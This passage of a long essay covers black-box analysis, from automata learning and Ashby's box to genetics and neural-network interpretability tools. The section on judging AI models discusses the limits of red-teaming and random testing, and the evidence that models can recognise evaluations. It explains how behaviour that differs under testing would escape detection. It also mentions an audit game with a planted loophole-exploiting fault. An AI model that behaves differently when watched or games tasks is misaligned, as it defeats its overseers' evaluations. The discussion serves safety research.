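4. If the teacher gives a counterexample, find the first place where the table misleads. To do this, replace the beginning of the counterexample with the access sequence for the state that the table says it leads to, and check whether the lamp at the end still comes out right. Trying this at different points locates a single press that leads to a state the table has confused with another. Add that state to the access list, add the remaining presses to the test list, and return to step 2.

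The notes work through a machine with buttons *a* and *b* whose lamp is on when the number of *b*'s since the reset is 3, 7, 11 and so on. At first the learner presses each button once, sees no light, and proposes a table with one state in which the lamp is always off. The teacher replies with *bbb*. The learner finds that the state after one *b* differs from the starting state, because two more *b*'s light the lamp from the first but not from the second. Her next table has two states but still never lights the lamp, so the teacher can give *bbb* again. This time she discovers the state after *bb*, and then, in step 2, the state after *bbb*. Her records now look like this:

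| Access sequence | Lamp now | Lamp after *b* | Lamp after *bb* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | off | off | off |
| *b* | off | off | on |
| *bb* | off | on | off |
| *bbb* | on | off | off |

All four rows are different, and a fourth *b* leads back to a state that matches the first row. The learner proposes a four-state table, and the teacher confirms that it is correct.

L* is fast because every wrong table leads to at least one new state. If the smallest table for the machine has *m* states, the learner needs at most *m* equivalence queries. With *k* buttons, and counterexamples of at most *n* presses, the number of ordinary tests is at most about

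m²(1 + k) + m · log₂ n

For the 40-digit lock, this comes to fewer than 6,000 tests if the teacher always gives the shortest counterexample. At 1,000 tests a second, the learner would finish within six seconds instead of 35 years. Her first table predicts that the lamp never lights, which is wrong for exactly one sequence, so the teacher has to tell her the code. She then uses ordinary tests to work out the states along the way. An equivalence query always gives her either an example of an exception or a guarantee that none exists, which ordinary testing can't do.

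Outside a classroom, there is seldom anyone who can answer such a query, so the usual substitute is to test the proposed table on random sequences. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compared equivalence queries with a standard from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, under which a learner who sees random samples only has to be probably and approximately right. If a table is wrong for a fraction *e* of sequences, the chance that it passes *N* random tests is (1 − *e*)ᴺ. A table that is wrong once in a thousand times has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests. A learner whose table passes them all can therefore be fairly confident that it fails less often than that, provided the sequences she meets later come from the same source as her tests. "The lamp never lights" easily meets this standard when buttons are pressed at random, because random presses rarely enter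 the code, but a bank could not rely on that description if a burglar had the code.

### The Ashby Box

Many people seem to have concluded from a small machine Ashby built in the 1960s that some black boxes cannot be analysed. He built it while working at the University of Illinois, in the Biological Computer Laboratory run by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. Fischer and Cretu tell the machine's history in a chapter of Gómez-Venegas's *Frictions* (2023). An earlier device of Ashby's, completed in 1954, had four switches, four lamps, a plugboard and a crank that moved it from one state to the next. He tried to steer it towards outputs he had chosen, but with many plugboard settings he had little or no control.

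The later machine, known as the Ashby Box, is simpler. It is an aluminium case with two toggle switches and two lamps. When someone flips a switch, the case rumbles and the lamps change with no apparent pattern. Its owners have always kept the workings secret. Ricardo Uribe, who looked after the box from the mid-1970s until his death in 2019, said that only he ever opened it, to give it a drop of oil.

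The box is labeled "Ashby's Elementary NTM", short for "non-trivial machine". Von Foerster called a machine trivial if each input always produces the same output, as with a doorbell. In a non-trivial machine, the output also depends on a hidden internal state, and each operation changes that state. A light with a pull cord is an example, since the same pull turns it on or off depending on what the last pull did. Von Foerster also applied the distinction to children. He told of one who answered "green" when asked what two times three is, and he complained that schools try to turn children into trivial machines.

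According to von Foerster, Ashby gave the box to graduate students who wanted to work with him and told them to figure it out by morning. Late that night, von Foerster saw them filling in tables and advised them to give up, but they were still trying at six. Ashby then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Von Foerster later called analysing the box "absolutely impossible".

That conclusion doesn't follow from having a hidden state or from the number of possibilities. The machine that counts *b*'s also has hidden states, and L* learns it completely. Each useful test can eliminate a large share of the possibilities, just as twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one object from a million.

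The figure of 10¹²⁶ does not fit von Foerster's description of the box. The two switches have four settings and the two lamps show four patterns, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to match settings with patterns. Von Foerster said the box had four inner states, and if each has one of the 256 matchings, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. Including every possible rule for moving between the states raises the total to only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Fischer and Cretu therefore worked backwards from 10¹²⁶ and found that 52 states would come closest, since 256⁵² is about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵. Telephone exchanges of the period used a 52-position rotary switch called a uniselector, and Ashby had used uniselectors in an earlier machine.

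This is only a guess about the original, which Fischer and Cretu chose not to open. But they built two working versions on this principle in 2018 and 2019, one with 26 positions and one with 52. They gave each position one of the 256 matchings at random, and wired the switches so that every flip moves the uniselector on by one position. They found that using these versions was generally indistinguishable from using the original. They write that the device appears "forever enigmatic" without the information needed to predict it, which they calculated as almost 422 bits for the 52-position version. That total includes 8 bits for the matching at each position and 5.7 bits for the uniselector's current position.

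For someone who knows the design, though, 422 bits is not much. The two lamps provide up to two bits after every flip. Suppose she flips one switch at a time. Each flip changes the number of switches that are up from odd to even or back, and the uniselector has an even number of positions, so she meets only two of the four settings at each position. She can record the lamps for one of these on the first turn of the uniselector and for the other on the second. After about 104 flips, she can predict the result of every further single flip.

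A student who knew nothing about uniselectors could make some progress by flipping the two switches alternately. On either version, the lamps would repeat the same sequence every 52 flips. She couldn't be sure the repetition would last, because the box might contain one of Moore's counters, but she would have a good hypothesis. Perhaps Ashby's students never tried such a repetitive test, or perhaps the original is less regular than the copies.

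Von Foerster's claim holds for an experimenter who can assume nothing about the box, but probably not for one who knows what kind of box it is. Cretu (2019) used this kind of knowledge in *Learning the Ashby Box*. He formally stated the assumptions implicit in the box's design and used them to develop an algorithm for a controller that learns to control machines of that class. To keep control, the controller must itself be a non-trivial machine that builds and rebuilds its way of responding as it interacts with the box.

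Few people can get to the original Ashby box, so Fischer and Hengjie Li designed the most recent version, a hand-held one for demonstration. It has two switches, two small lights and a microcontroller, and they published it in 2025 as an "Elementary Non-Trivial Machine". Xu and Bacon (2025), in *The Ashby Box as Situated Object within Context*, see it as a shift from reproducing the original object to reproducing the experience of using it. They ask how to judge whether it succeeds, and suggest studying the people who use it.

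### Judging an AI model by its answers

A language model, the sort of neural network behind a chatbot, looks like a non-trivial machine to its users because the same question can get different answers at different points in a conversation. But in the usual design, the program gives the network the whole conversation so far for each reply. The network's weights do not change as it runs, so it is a trivial machine if one counts all of that text as the input and switches off any random choice between possible next words. In principle, one could list every input with its output. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, a list of all the inputs 1,000 items long would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries.

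Testers can restart such a model at will, but they have no teacher who can reliably answer no to a question like "Does this model ever give instructions for making a poison?" People who deliberately try to get bad answers from a model do part of the teacher's job, because they sometimes find a counterexample. A single counterexample proves that the model can fail, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it never will.

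Random testing provides statistical evidence of how often a model fails. If a model answers acceptably on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 such prompts. That may be good enough for a program that recommends films, but a service that handles a hundred million prompts a day could still fail up to 30,000 times daily. The estimate also does not apply if the test prompts differ from real ones in a way that affects the answers.

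There is some evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to classify them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The experiment did not establish that models behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model did, any sign of real use would trigger the different behaviour, so it would be common outside tests, but testers would miss it as long as their prompts lacked such a sign. More prompts of the same sort would not help, though prompts copied from real conversations might.

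A defender of testing can reply that Moore's impostor and the 40-digit lock are artificial. Someone has to design them to pass the tests, whereas training tends to produce networks that treat similar inputs similarly, so a good sample of answers is a fair guide to the rest. This argument is reasonable, and the tendency it describes is probably why testing works as well as it does. But it assumes that the model is the kind of machine that treats similar inputs similarly. A tester needs some basis for that assumption other than the model's answers, because a well-made impostor would have given the same ones. She might find it in how the developers trained the model or in the model's activations while it answers.

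## Does opening a box end the problem?

A tester who cannot trust a machine's outputs can look inside it, but she will find parts with workings of their own. Ashby called even a bicycle a black box, because nobody can see the forces that hold its metal together. Some later cyberneticians went further and argued that every opened box contains more black boxes, so opening one never fully explains it. If they are right, tools for looking inside neural networks can only move the problem to a smaller scale.

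### Black, white and grey boxes

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its name in *Cybernetics* (1948). In the preface to its second edition (1961), he contrasted black boxes with white boxes. An engineer builds a white box to a plan, so that it produces a relation between input and output that she chose in advance.

Wiener wanted to use white boxes to copy black ones. In his method, an engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes. She multiplies the black box's output by the output of each white box and averages the products over time. Each average determines how much that white box contributes to the copy.

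A toy version shows why this works. Suppose that the input at each tick is +1 or −1 at random, and that the output depends only on the present input and the one before:

| Present input | Previous input | Black box's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

The engineer has three white boxes: one repeats the present input, one repeats the previous input, and one multiplies the two inputs together. The engineer multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output and averages the results over the four rows. The average is (5 − 1 + 5 − 1)/4 = 2 for the present input, 0 for the previous input and 3 for the product of both inputs. The copy's output is therefore twice the present input plus three times the product of both inputs, which matches the black box in every row.

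The engineer now has a machine that she understands completely and that behaves like the black box, but she hasn't opened the box itself. Wiener noted that the copy's internal structure may be "vastly different" from the original's. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes explaining an opaque model as searching for a more interpretable model that approximates it. In AI too, someone who understands the substitute may still be wrong about how the original works.

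In *A General Black Box Theory*, the philosopher Mario Bunge (1963) built a theory on inputs and outputs, partly to show the limits of that approach. He represented every stimulus and response as a channel between a box and its surroundings. His examples were boxes that transmit a signal perfectly, damp it or amplify it, and he meant the theory to apply to physical, biological and social systems. He also called it "superficial" because it ignores both the structure of the box and the nature of what goes in and out, so the same damping box could represent a shock absorber or a cautious committee.

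Norwood Russell Hanson, another philosopher of science, saw the black box as the first stage of a theory, according to Mattioli and colleagues, who cite his book *The Concept of the Positron* (1963). At first, scientists have a rule that gives answers, but they can't see how it works. The theory becomes a grey box when they can see some of its structure, and a glass box when they can see all of it.

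### Can anyone reach the glass box?

The British cybernetician Ranulph Glanville thought that opening a box does not end the problem. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (1982), he called a box black when an observer doesn't know what is going on inside it and white when she believes she does. To learn about a box, she has to act on it and respond to what it does, so she and the box form a system. A second observer looking at that system from outside sees only a larger black box, even if the first thinks she has understood everything. A third observer could study the second in the same way, and so on.

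In *Darkening the Black Box*, Glanville adds that the regress also runs inwards, since each black box may consist of further boxes and observers. He considers it an illusion that anyone ever "whitens" a box, because a box that has behaved consistently so far may not do so tomorrow. He thinks an observer should ask whether her description works, not whether it is true. In *Behaving Well*, Glanville (2003) even suggests that there may be no demonstrable connection between a system's internal organisation and its behaviour. He thinks an observer who claims that one causes the other is talking about her own account of what she saw.

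Moore proved the point about tomorrow with his impostor machines. But it applies to all beliefs about the future, including the belief that a bicycle will still have two wheels in the morning, and such beliefs are more naturally called fallible than illusory. The outward regress is a weaker argument. An outsider may be unable to follow a conversation between two engineers, but this is not evidence that the engineers misunderstand each other.

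An experimenter can test the connection between organisation and behaviour by changing something inside the box and watching what happens. If she changes the weight of −2 to 0 in the small network described earlier, the output for two 1s goes from 0 to 2, and it returns to 0 when she restores the weight. Glanville could reply that this too is only an observer's account, but that would be true of every causal claim in science, not just claims about neural networks.

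Glanville's claim that nobody can open a black box is true by definition. *Glanville's 'Black Box'* (Nizami, 2020) quotes later papers in which Glanville calls the box a concept rather than a physical object, with no inside to see. Bomb-sights and neural networks do have insides, so the claim doesn't apply to them.

Nizami also found that Glanville's account changed between 1982 and 2009. In the earlier version, a newcomer could probe the inner box directly and ignore its first observer. In the later one, she could probe the box and its observer only as a single unit. Glanville gave no reason for the change. Nizami suggests that Glanville was first thinking of von Foerster's trivial machines, which an observer can probe without disturbing them, and later of non-trivial ones.

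But a non-trivial machine can consist entirely of trivial ones. Nizami uses an example of von Foerster's, a machine with two hidden states that takes letters as inputs. For three of the letters, the outputs are:

| Letter | Output in state I | Output in state II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |

The letter S also switches the machine to its other state, while U leaves the state alone. Entering U, S and A in turn gives 111 if the machine started in state I and 000 if it started in state II. The machine contains only two fixed lists, one for the output and one for the next state. Anyone who has both lists and knows the starting state can predict everything the machine will do, even though it looks erratic from outside. Nizami concludes that the core of any black box contains two or more white boxes, "required to stay in".

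"Any" is too strong, because the lists are abstractions and a real machine that follows them contains relays or transistors with workings of their own. Still, the example shows that a machine can be baffling from outside without being mysterious at every level, and a person can use the two lists without a theory of transistors.

Andrew Pickering, a historian of science, welcomes the mystery. *Pickering's Cybernetics* (Pickering, 2025) contrasts the knowable world of physics with the world as his favourite cyberneticians saw it, "ultimately unknowable" and always able to surprise people. Rather than give up, he wants people to find out what the world will do by acting on it and adapting to the results, for example in managing floods and wildfires. Wiener's ideas had grown in a similar way. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces how a wartime device for predicting aircraft movements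 became, together with the notion of the black box, Wiener's model for understanding the universe.

Pickering admits that no cybernetician stated his view explicitly, and Ashby does not fit it well. Pickering calls the cybernetic world "emergent", whereas Ashby thought people use that word when they know too little about the parts. So unknowability is Pickering's interpretation of cybernetics, not an experimental finding. One of his examples of something knowable is the DNA helix, which scientists reached by opening one box after another for nearly a century.

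### From Mendel's peas to DNA

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on pea plants in 1866. When he crossed a line of peas that had round seeds with a line that had wrinkled ones, all the resulting seeds were round. He let the plants from those seeds fertilise themselves, and in the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of nearly three to one.

Mendel supposed that each plant has two hereditary factors for seed shape and passes on one of them at random. If R is the factor for round seeds and r the factor for wrinkled ones, a hybrid has one of each, and its offspring are RR, Rr, rR and rr equally often. One R is enough to make a seed round, so three in four are round. The scheme also predicts that two-thirds of those round seeds are hybrids. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds, and 372 of them, or 66 per cent, produced both round and wrinkled seeds.

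*History of Science, Black-Boxing Style*, a chapter of the philosopher Marco Nathan's book *Black Boxes* (2021), credits Mendel with founding genetics even though he had almost no idea what genes are, how they work or whether they physically exist.

The next opening showed where Mendel's factors, now called genes, are located. Mendel had found that seed shape and seed colour are inherited independently, but the American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan found that fruit flies often inherit certain traits together. In the 1910s he and his students explained this by placing the genes for those traits on the same chromosome, a threadlike structure visible under a microscope in dividing cells. They took genes to be farther apart the more often their traits separated, and used this to map the genes. The maps did not show what a gene was. In his Nobel lecture of 1934, Morgan said that geneticists did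 not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference to their experiments.

In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA could carry a trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Nine years later, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure. DNA has two strands, each a sequence of chemical units called bases. There are four kinds of base, and each pairs with only one of the others, so if the strands separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner. The structure explained how a cell could copy its genes, but not how a sequence of bases could make a pea round. In his 1961 preface, Wiener questioned even the account of copying. He objected that a template is static and tentatively suggested that genes might carry their identity in the frequencies of molecular spectra.

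By 1966, biochemists had worked out how sequences of three bases specify the components of proteins, but plant geneticists in Norwich did not explain Mendel's wrinkled peas until 1990. In these peas, about 800 extra bases interrupt the gene for an enzyme that helps make starch. The seeds contain less starch and more sugar, so they take up more water as they grow and then shrivel as they dry.

No part in that account has the specific function of making wrinkles. Radick, in *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, writes that thoughtful biologists have insisted for over a century that a "gene for" a trait is shorthand for a difference in a chromosome that makes a difference to the organism when everything else is equal. So each opening of the box also changed what people thought they were looking for.

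The history of the gene fits the claim that there is always another box. The starch enzyme's mechanism depends on how the protein folds, which in turn depends on forces between atoms. But these further questions did not undo the answers biologists already had. Mendel's factors still explain the three-to-one ratio, and DNA explains why there are such factors. Opening each box also let people do new things. Morgan could predict which traits would separate, and a geneticist today can test a pea's DNA and know whether it will wrinkle before it dries.

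### Leaving a box closed

In Nathan's view, Mendel succeeded partly because he skilfully set the mechanism of inheritance aside. Chemists in 1866 could not have told him what his factors consisted of, and if he had waited to find out, he would never have done his pea experiments. Charles Darwin, too, explained how organisms and their traits are distributed across the globe without knowing how inheritance works. Nathan sees the black box as a technique for making ignorance productive, and thinks part of a scientist's skill is choosing which boxes to leave closed.

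People also treat systems as black boxes even when they can see inside them. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of estimating how much carbon dioxide a city produces. This requires knowing how much fuel enters the city, but not which chimney the smoke came from.

*Triangulating my interpretation of methods*, a review of Nathan's book, finds only one case in it where leaving a box closed was clearly a mistake. In that case, the psychologist B. F. Skinner removed some factors from his causal explanations altogether. But Skinner may not be a good example, because he wrote in *About Behaviorism* that an organism "cannot be adequately treated simply as a black box", and he asked people to separate what they know about its inside from what they infer.

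One reasonable test of whether a closed box matters is whether its contents could change the answer to the question being asked. Mendel could ignore chemistry because any substance that passed on one factor out of two at random would have given the same ratio. A doctor can't ignore what is inside her skin classifier if it may be relying on rulers in the photographs, because that affects whether it will work in a clinic where nobody uses rulers.

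Pointing out a closed box can also encourage people to open it. *Supporting Students' Mechanistic Reasoning Through Black-Box Pedagogy* (Livni Alcasid and Haskel-Ittah, 2026) studied a teaching unit that drew students' attention to the gaps in scientific explanations. The students moved from broad causal claims towards mechanisms, asked more productive questions about what was missing, and considered which gaps to leave alone.

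The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the term "black box" for something people close because it works. In *Opening Pandora's Black Box*, the introduction to *Science in Action* (1987), he describes a researcher, John Whittaker, who relies on a computer and on the double helix. Whittaker knows that the computer needs small repairs every week and that biologists, including Crick, see problems in the theory surrounding DNA. But he doesn't have to redesign the computer or rethink the shape of the helix, so he can treat both as black boxes. Latour called this blackboxing. The more successful a piece of science or technology is, the less people notice the work that went into it.

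In this sense the double helix was an open box in 1953 and a closed one by the 1980s, although biologists had not lost any of the knowledge behind it. Anyone can reopen it by reading the papers. A neural network's weights are not a black box of this kind, because there was never an explanation of them that people could take for granted once it proved successful.

### If every box is black

The essay *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) accepts the universal claim and concludes that the term "black box" does more harm than good. It starts from a dilemma posed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning. Should a cancer patient be allowed to choose an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of patients but cannot explain how it works, over a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent? Peter Wang, head of the software company Anaconda, replied that people already accept black boxes when they swallow a pill.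 If the pill, the program and the human surgeon are all black boxes, the label doesn't help the patient choose between them. The essay adds that the label distracts people from things they can see without opening anything, such as what data they give a machine and what they use it for.

The label is just as unhelpful for describing progress. The gene was a black box in 1866 and, by Ashby's standard, still was in 1990, so the label doesn't reflect what biologists learned in between. By the same standard, a neural network would still be a black box after researchers had explained it perfectly. Since no discovery could count against the claim that a network is a black box in this sense, the claim gives no reason to predict that AI researchers will fail.

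Ashby's defenders can reply that he was describing a relation between an observer and an object, which can vary by degree. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* says black box theory deals with systems of which "not all" is open to direct observation, so part of such a system may be observable. Moore compared his rule against opening a machine to the difference between a psychiatrist and a brain surgeon, who may have the same patient but different access.

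*Learning human preferences*, a post on an AI forum, distinguishes several degrees of access to a system. Partial black-box access means knowing how the system behaves in some situations, and full black-box access means knowing how it behaves in all of them. White-box access means knowing the algorithm, and "structured white-box access" means having a complete diagram with the parts labelled. Mendel had partial black-box access to inheritance, and the geneticists of 1990 had something close to a labelled diagram of one path from a gene to a seed. The developers of a neural network have every number in it but few of the labels, and a patient it assesses may see only its output.

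This reply answers the objection, but it reduces the universal claim to a warning that every explanation leaves something out. Leaving the chemistry of sugar and water unexplained does not weaken the explanation of wrinkled peas. In a dispute about AI, the important issue is whether seeing more of a system would answer the question someone is asking about it.

The example of the gene does not guarantee that the answer will be yes. Mendel could make a start because a single gene determines whether a pea is round or wrinkled. Human height is also largely hereditary, but in 2022 geneticists who had compared the DNA of 5.4 million people reported that about 12,000 variants were associated with it, most with tiny effects. If Mendel had studied human height instead of pea shape, he would have found no simple ratio to explain. The neural network behaviours that people most want to explain could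 turn out to be like pea shape or like height.

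## Why is AI opacity treated as an engineering problem?

Biologists took 124 years to get from Mendel's wrinkled peas to the broken starch gene that causes the wrinkling, mostly because they could not see the parts they were reasoning about. The developers of a neural network can see all its parts from the start. They chose the arithmetic, and they can record every activation, alter any weight and run identical copies as often as they like. But they lack a way to explain how the parts work together in terms a person can follow. Many AI researchers think that better tools will provide such an explanation, or that they can avoid the difficulty by building networks that are easier to understand.

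### What a network allows and a brain does not

Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know how a person who hears "the capital of the state containing Dallas" comes up with "Austin". Implanted electrodes can record at most a few thousand of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, and surgeons rarely implant them without a medical reason. She can't measure how strongly every neuron in a living brain affects the others, or switch off a dozen chosen cells in a volunteer and ask again. She can't even repeat the question under the same conditions, because the volunteer has already heard it.

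With a language model, a researcher can do all of these things in a few lines of code. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei encouraged neuroscientists to study interpretability partly because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Knowing a system's parts and how they connect doesn't guarantee an explanation of what it does. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and they still can't work out from the diagram alone what the worm will do. Optimists about AI can reply that the diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly one affects another, whereas a network's weights are exactly those strengths. This gives AI researchers a better starting point than the worm's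 biologists had, but it doesn't show that they will find an explanation.

Developers have to investigate their own systems because training, rather than a person, sets the weights. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind their systems' abilities, and they can produce those abilities without understanding them. In a footnote, Amodei lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain. These examples are hard to reconcile with the engineering view, since few people expect a new instrument to explain an economy in detail.

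Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, objects that such talk makes the systems seem more mysterious than they are. He agrees that nobody can trace how particular associations arise among so many weights, but he attributes this to scale and complexity. He says people know how language models work in general. He also says companies could publish their training data and the standing instructions they give their models. Outsiders often can't see the weights either.

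### A target for 2027

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" arriving between 2030 and 2035. He wanted faster progress because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before anyone could examine it properly.

His confidence came partly from an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

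Detecting a problem in a model requires less understanding than explaining the model. A doctor can see a tumour on a scan without being able to explain everything the surrounding organ does. Anthropic could therefore meet its detection target without fully explaining any of its models. It could also explain a great deal about them and still miss the target, if the faults were in the part it had not explained.

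### Why single neurons mix meanings

The obvious way to interpret a network is to check what activates each unit, or neuron. Amodei recounts that this sometimes worked in networks that classify images. Researchers found a "car detector" that responded to wheels low in the picture and to other signs of a car. But when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and concepts.

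They think this happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. They call this superposition. Here is how a network could store three concepts in only two numbers:

| Concept present | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| rabbit | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Someone who looks at only the first number can't tell rabbits from French. But a later part of the network can recover all three concepts by using both numbers. To check for Texas, it multiplies each number by the matching number in Texas's pair, (1, 0), and adds the results. If Texas is present, the total is 1. If rabbit or French is present, the total is −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. The same method works for rabbit and French.

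The drawback is that concepts can interfere with each other. If Texas and rabbit are both present, their rows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept scores only 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the rows cancel out and the network loses all three. This hardly matters if the three seldom appear together, as is true of most concepts.

### Separating the features

To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. In a simple version, it does this:

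f = max(0, E·x + b)
x̂ = D·f
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here *x* is the list of activations and *f* is a longer list of features. Training adjusts the numbers in *E*, *b* and *D*, and x̂ is an approximation of *x* rebuilt from the features. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

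In the example above, *x* has two numbers and *f* could have three. When Texas is present, *x* is (1, 0), and the autoencoder can rebuild it with a single feature whose entry in *D* is (1, 0). Training does not use the label "Texas". A researcher or another AI system chooses the label afterwards by reading passages in which the feature was active.

Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, so these were probably a small fraction of the total. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

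A list of features does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. To trace those steps, researchers can use a transcoder, which is built in much the same way but learns to predict a layer of neurons' output from its input, so it can replace those neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, describes a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature in one layer can contribute directly to any later layer.

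### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the phrase, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer would be the same either way, so it doesn't reveal which happened.

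The researchers replaced the model's neurons with the transcoder's features to make a "replacement model". It isn't a perfect copy, so they added "error nodes" to make up the difference on this prompt. They kept the model's attention, which moves information between words, and fixed its pattern to what it was when the original model read this sentence.

Once these things are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the researchers can calculate how much each one added. The result is an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the lines are contributions. They removed the points and lines that made little difference and manually grouped features with similar meanings. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that promoted the names of capitals. The "Texas" features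 and this group together activated features that promoted the word "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals.

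Suppressing features is a fairly crude test, since damage to many parts of a model might stop it from saying "Austin". In a more demanding test, the researchers ran the same analysis on a sentence about Oakland and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain unless it used those features to represent the state.

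The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt they studied.

They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is an informal figure for prompts they picked themselves. The cases they published were successes, and even in those they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture of one prompt in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. They write that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

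Lindsey and colleagues compare their task to biology and their tools to a microscope. Building a better microscope is an engineering project that companies can take on, but nobody can promise in advance that what it shows will be simple. They also doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to describe models, and expect to replace them.

### Reading the words in the middle

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer tool from Anthropic that doesn't need a replacement model. At each word of a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns this list into a score for each possible next word. The lens lets researchers read the list before the last layer.

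It works by asking what would happen if someone changed the halfway list slightly. The researchers calculated how much each small change would alter the final list, at that word and at all later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final list) / ∂(halfway list)

Multiplying the halfway list by *J*, and then applying the model's own calculation for the next word, gives a ranking of the words that such a list tends to make the model say sooner or later, whatever the context. With the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the top-ranked word was first 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

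The researchers tested the lens with swaps, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Texas. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it isn't in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the output changed to 6. They tried random swaps of this kind on 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the swap in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

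The pattern for "ant" might already contain some of the pattern for "6", in which case the swap would supply the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. If the "ant" swap worked only because it carried "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth in the network. Instead, the "ant" swap worked in earlier layers, which suggests that the model used this intermediate step to work out the answer.

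The lens reveals only part of what is happening in the model. The patterns it picks out never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. It handles only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings for roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. A word that appears in the lens also does not always affect what the model does. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, although "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for that task too.

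Anthropic says in its own summary of the work that a model prevented from using these patterns still talked normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". So the lens seems best suited to the step-by-step reasoning that people most want to check, and of little use for grammar or routine recall.

Outsiders can try the lens themselves, and Hugging Face's tutorial *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. The project also shows how useful full access can be. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of the human brain inspired the experiments, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged questions with the team in late May and early June, while the team was still revising its report, partly in response to them. Their finished commentary could discuss findings that did not exist when they wrote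 the first draft. Researchers who study human brains can seldom answer an objection within weeks.

### Where the target stands

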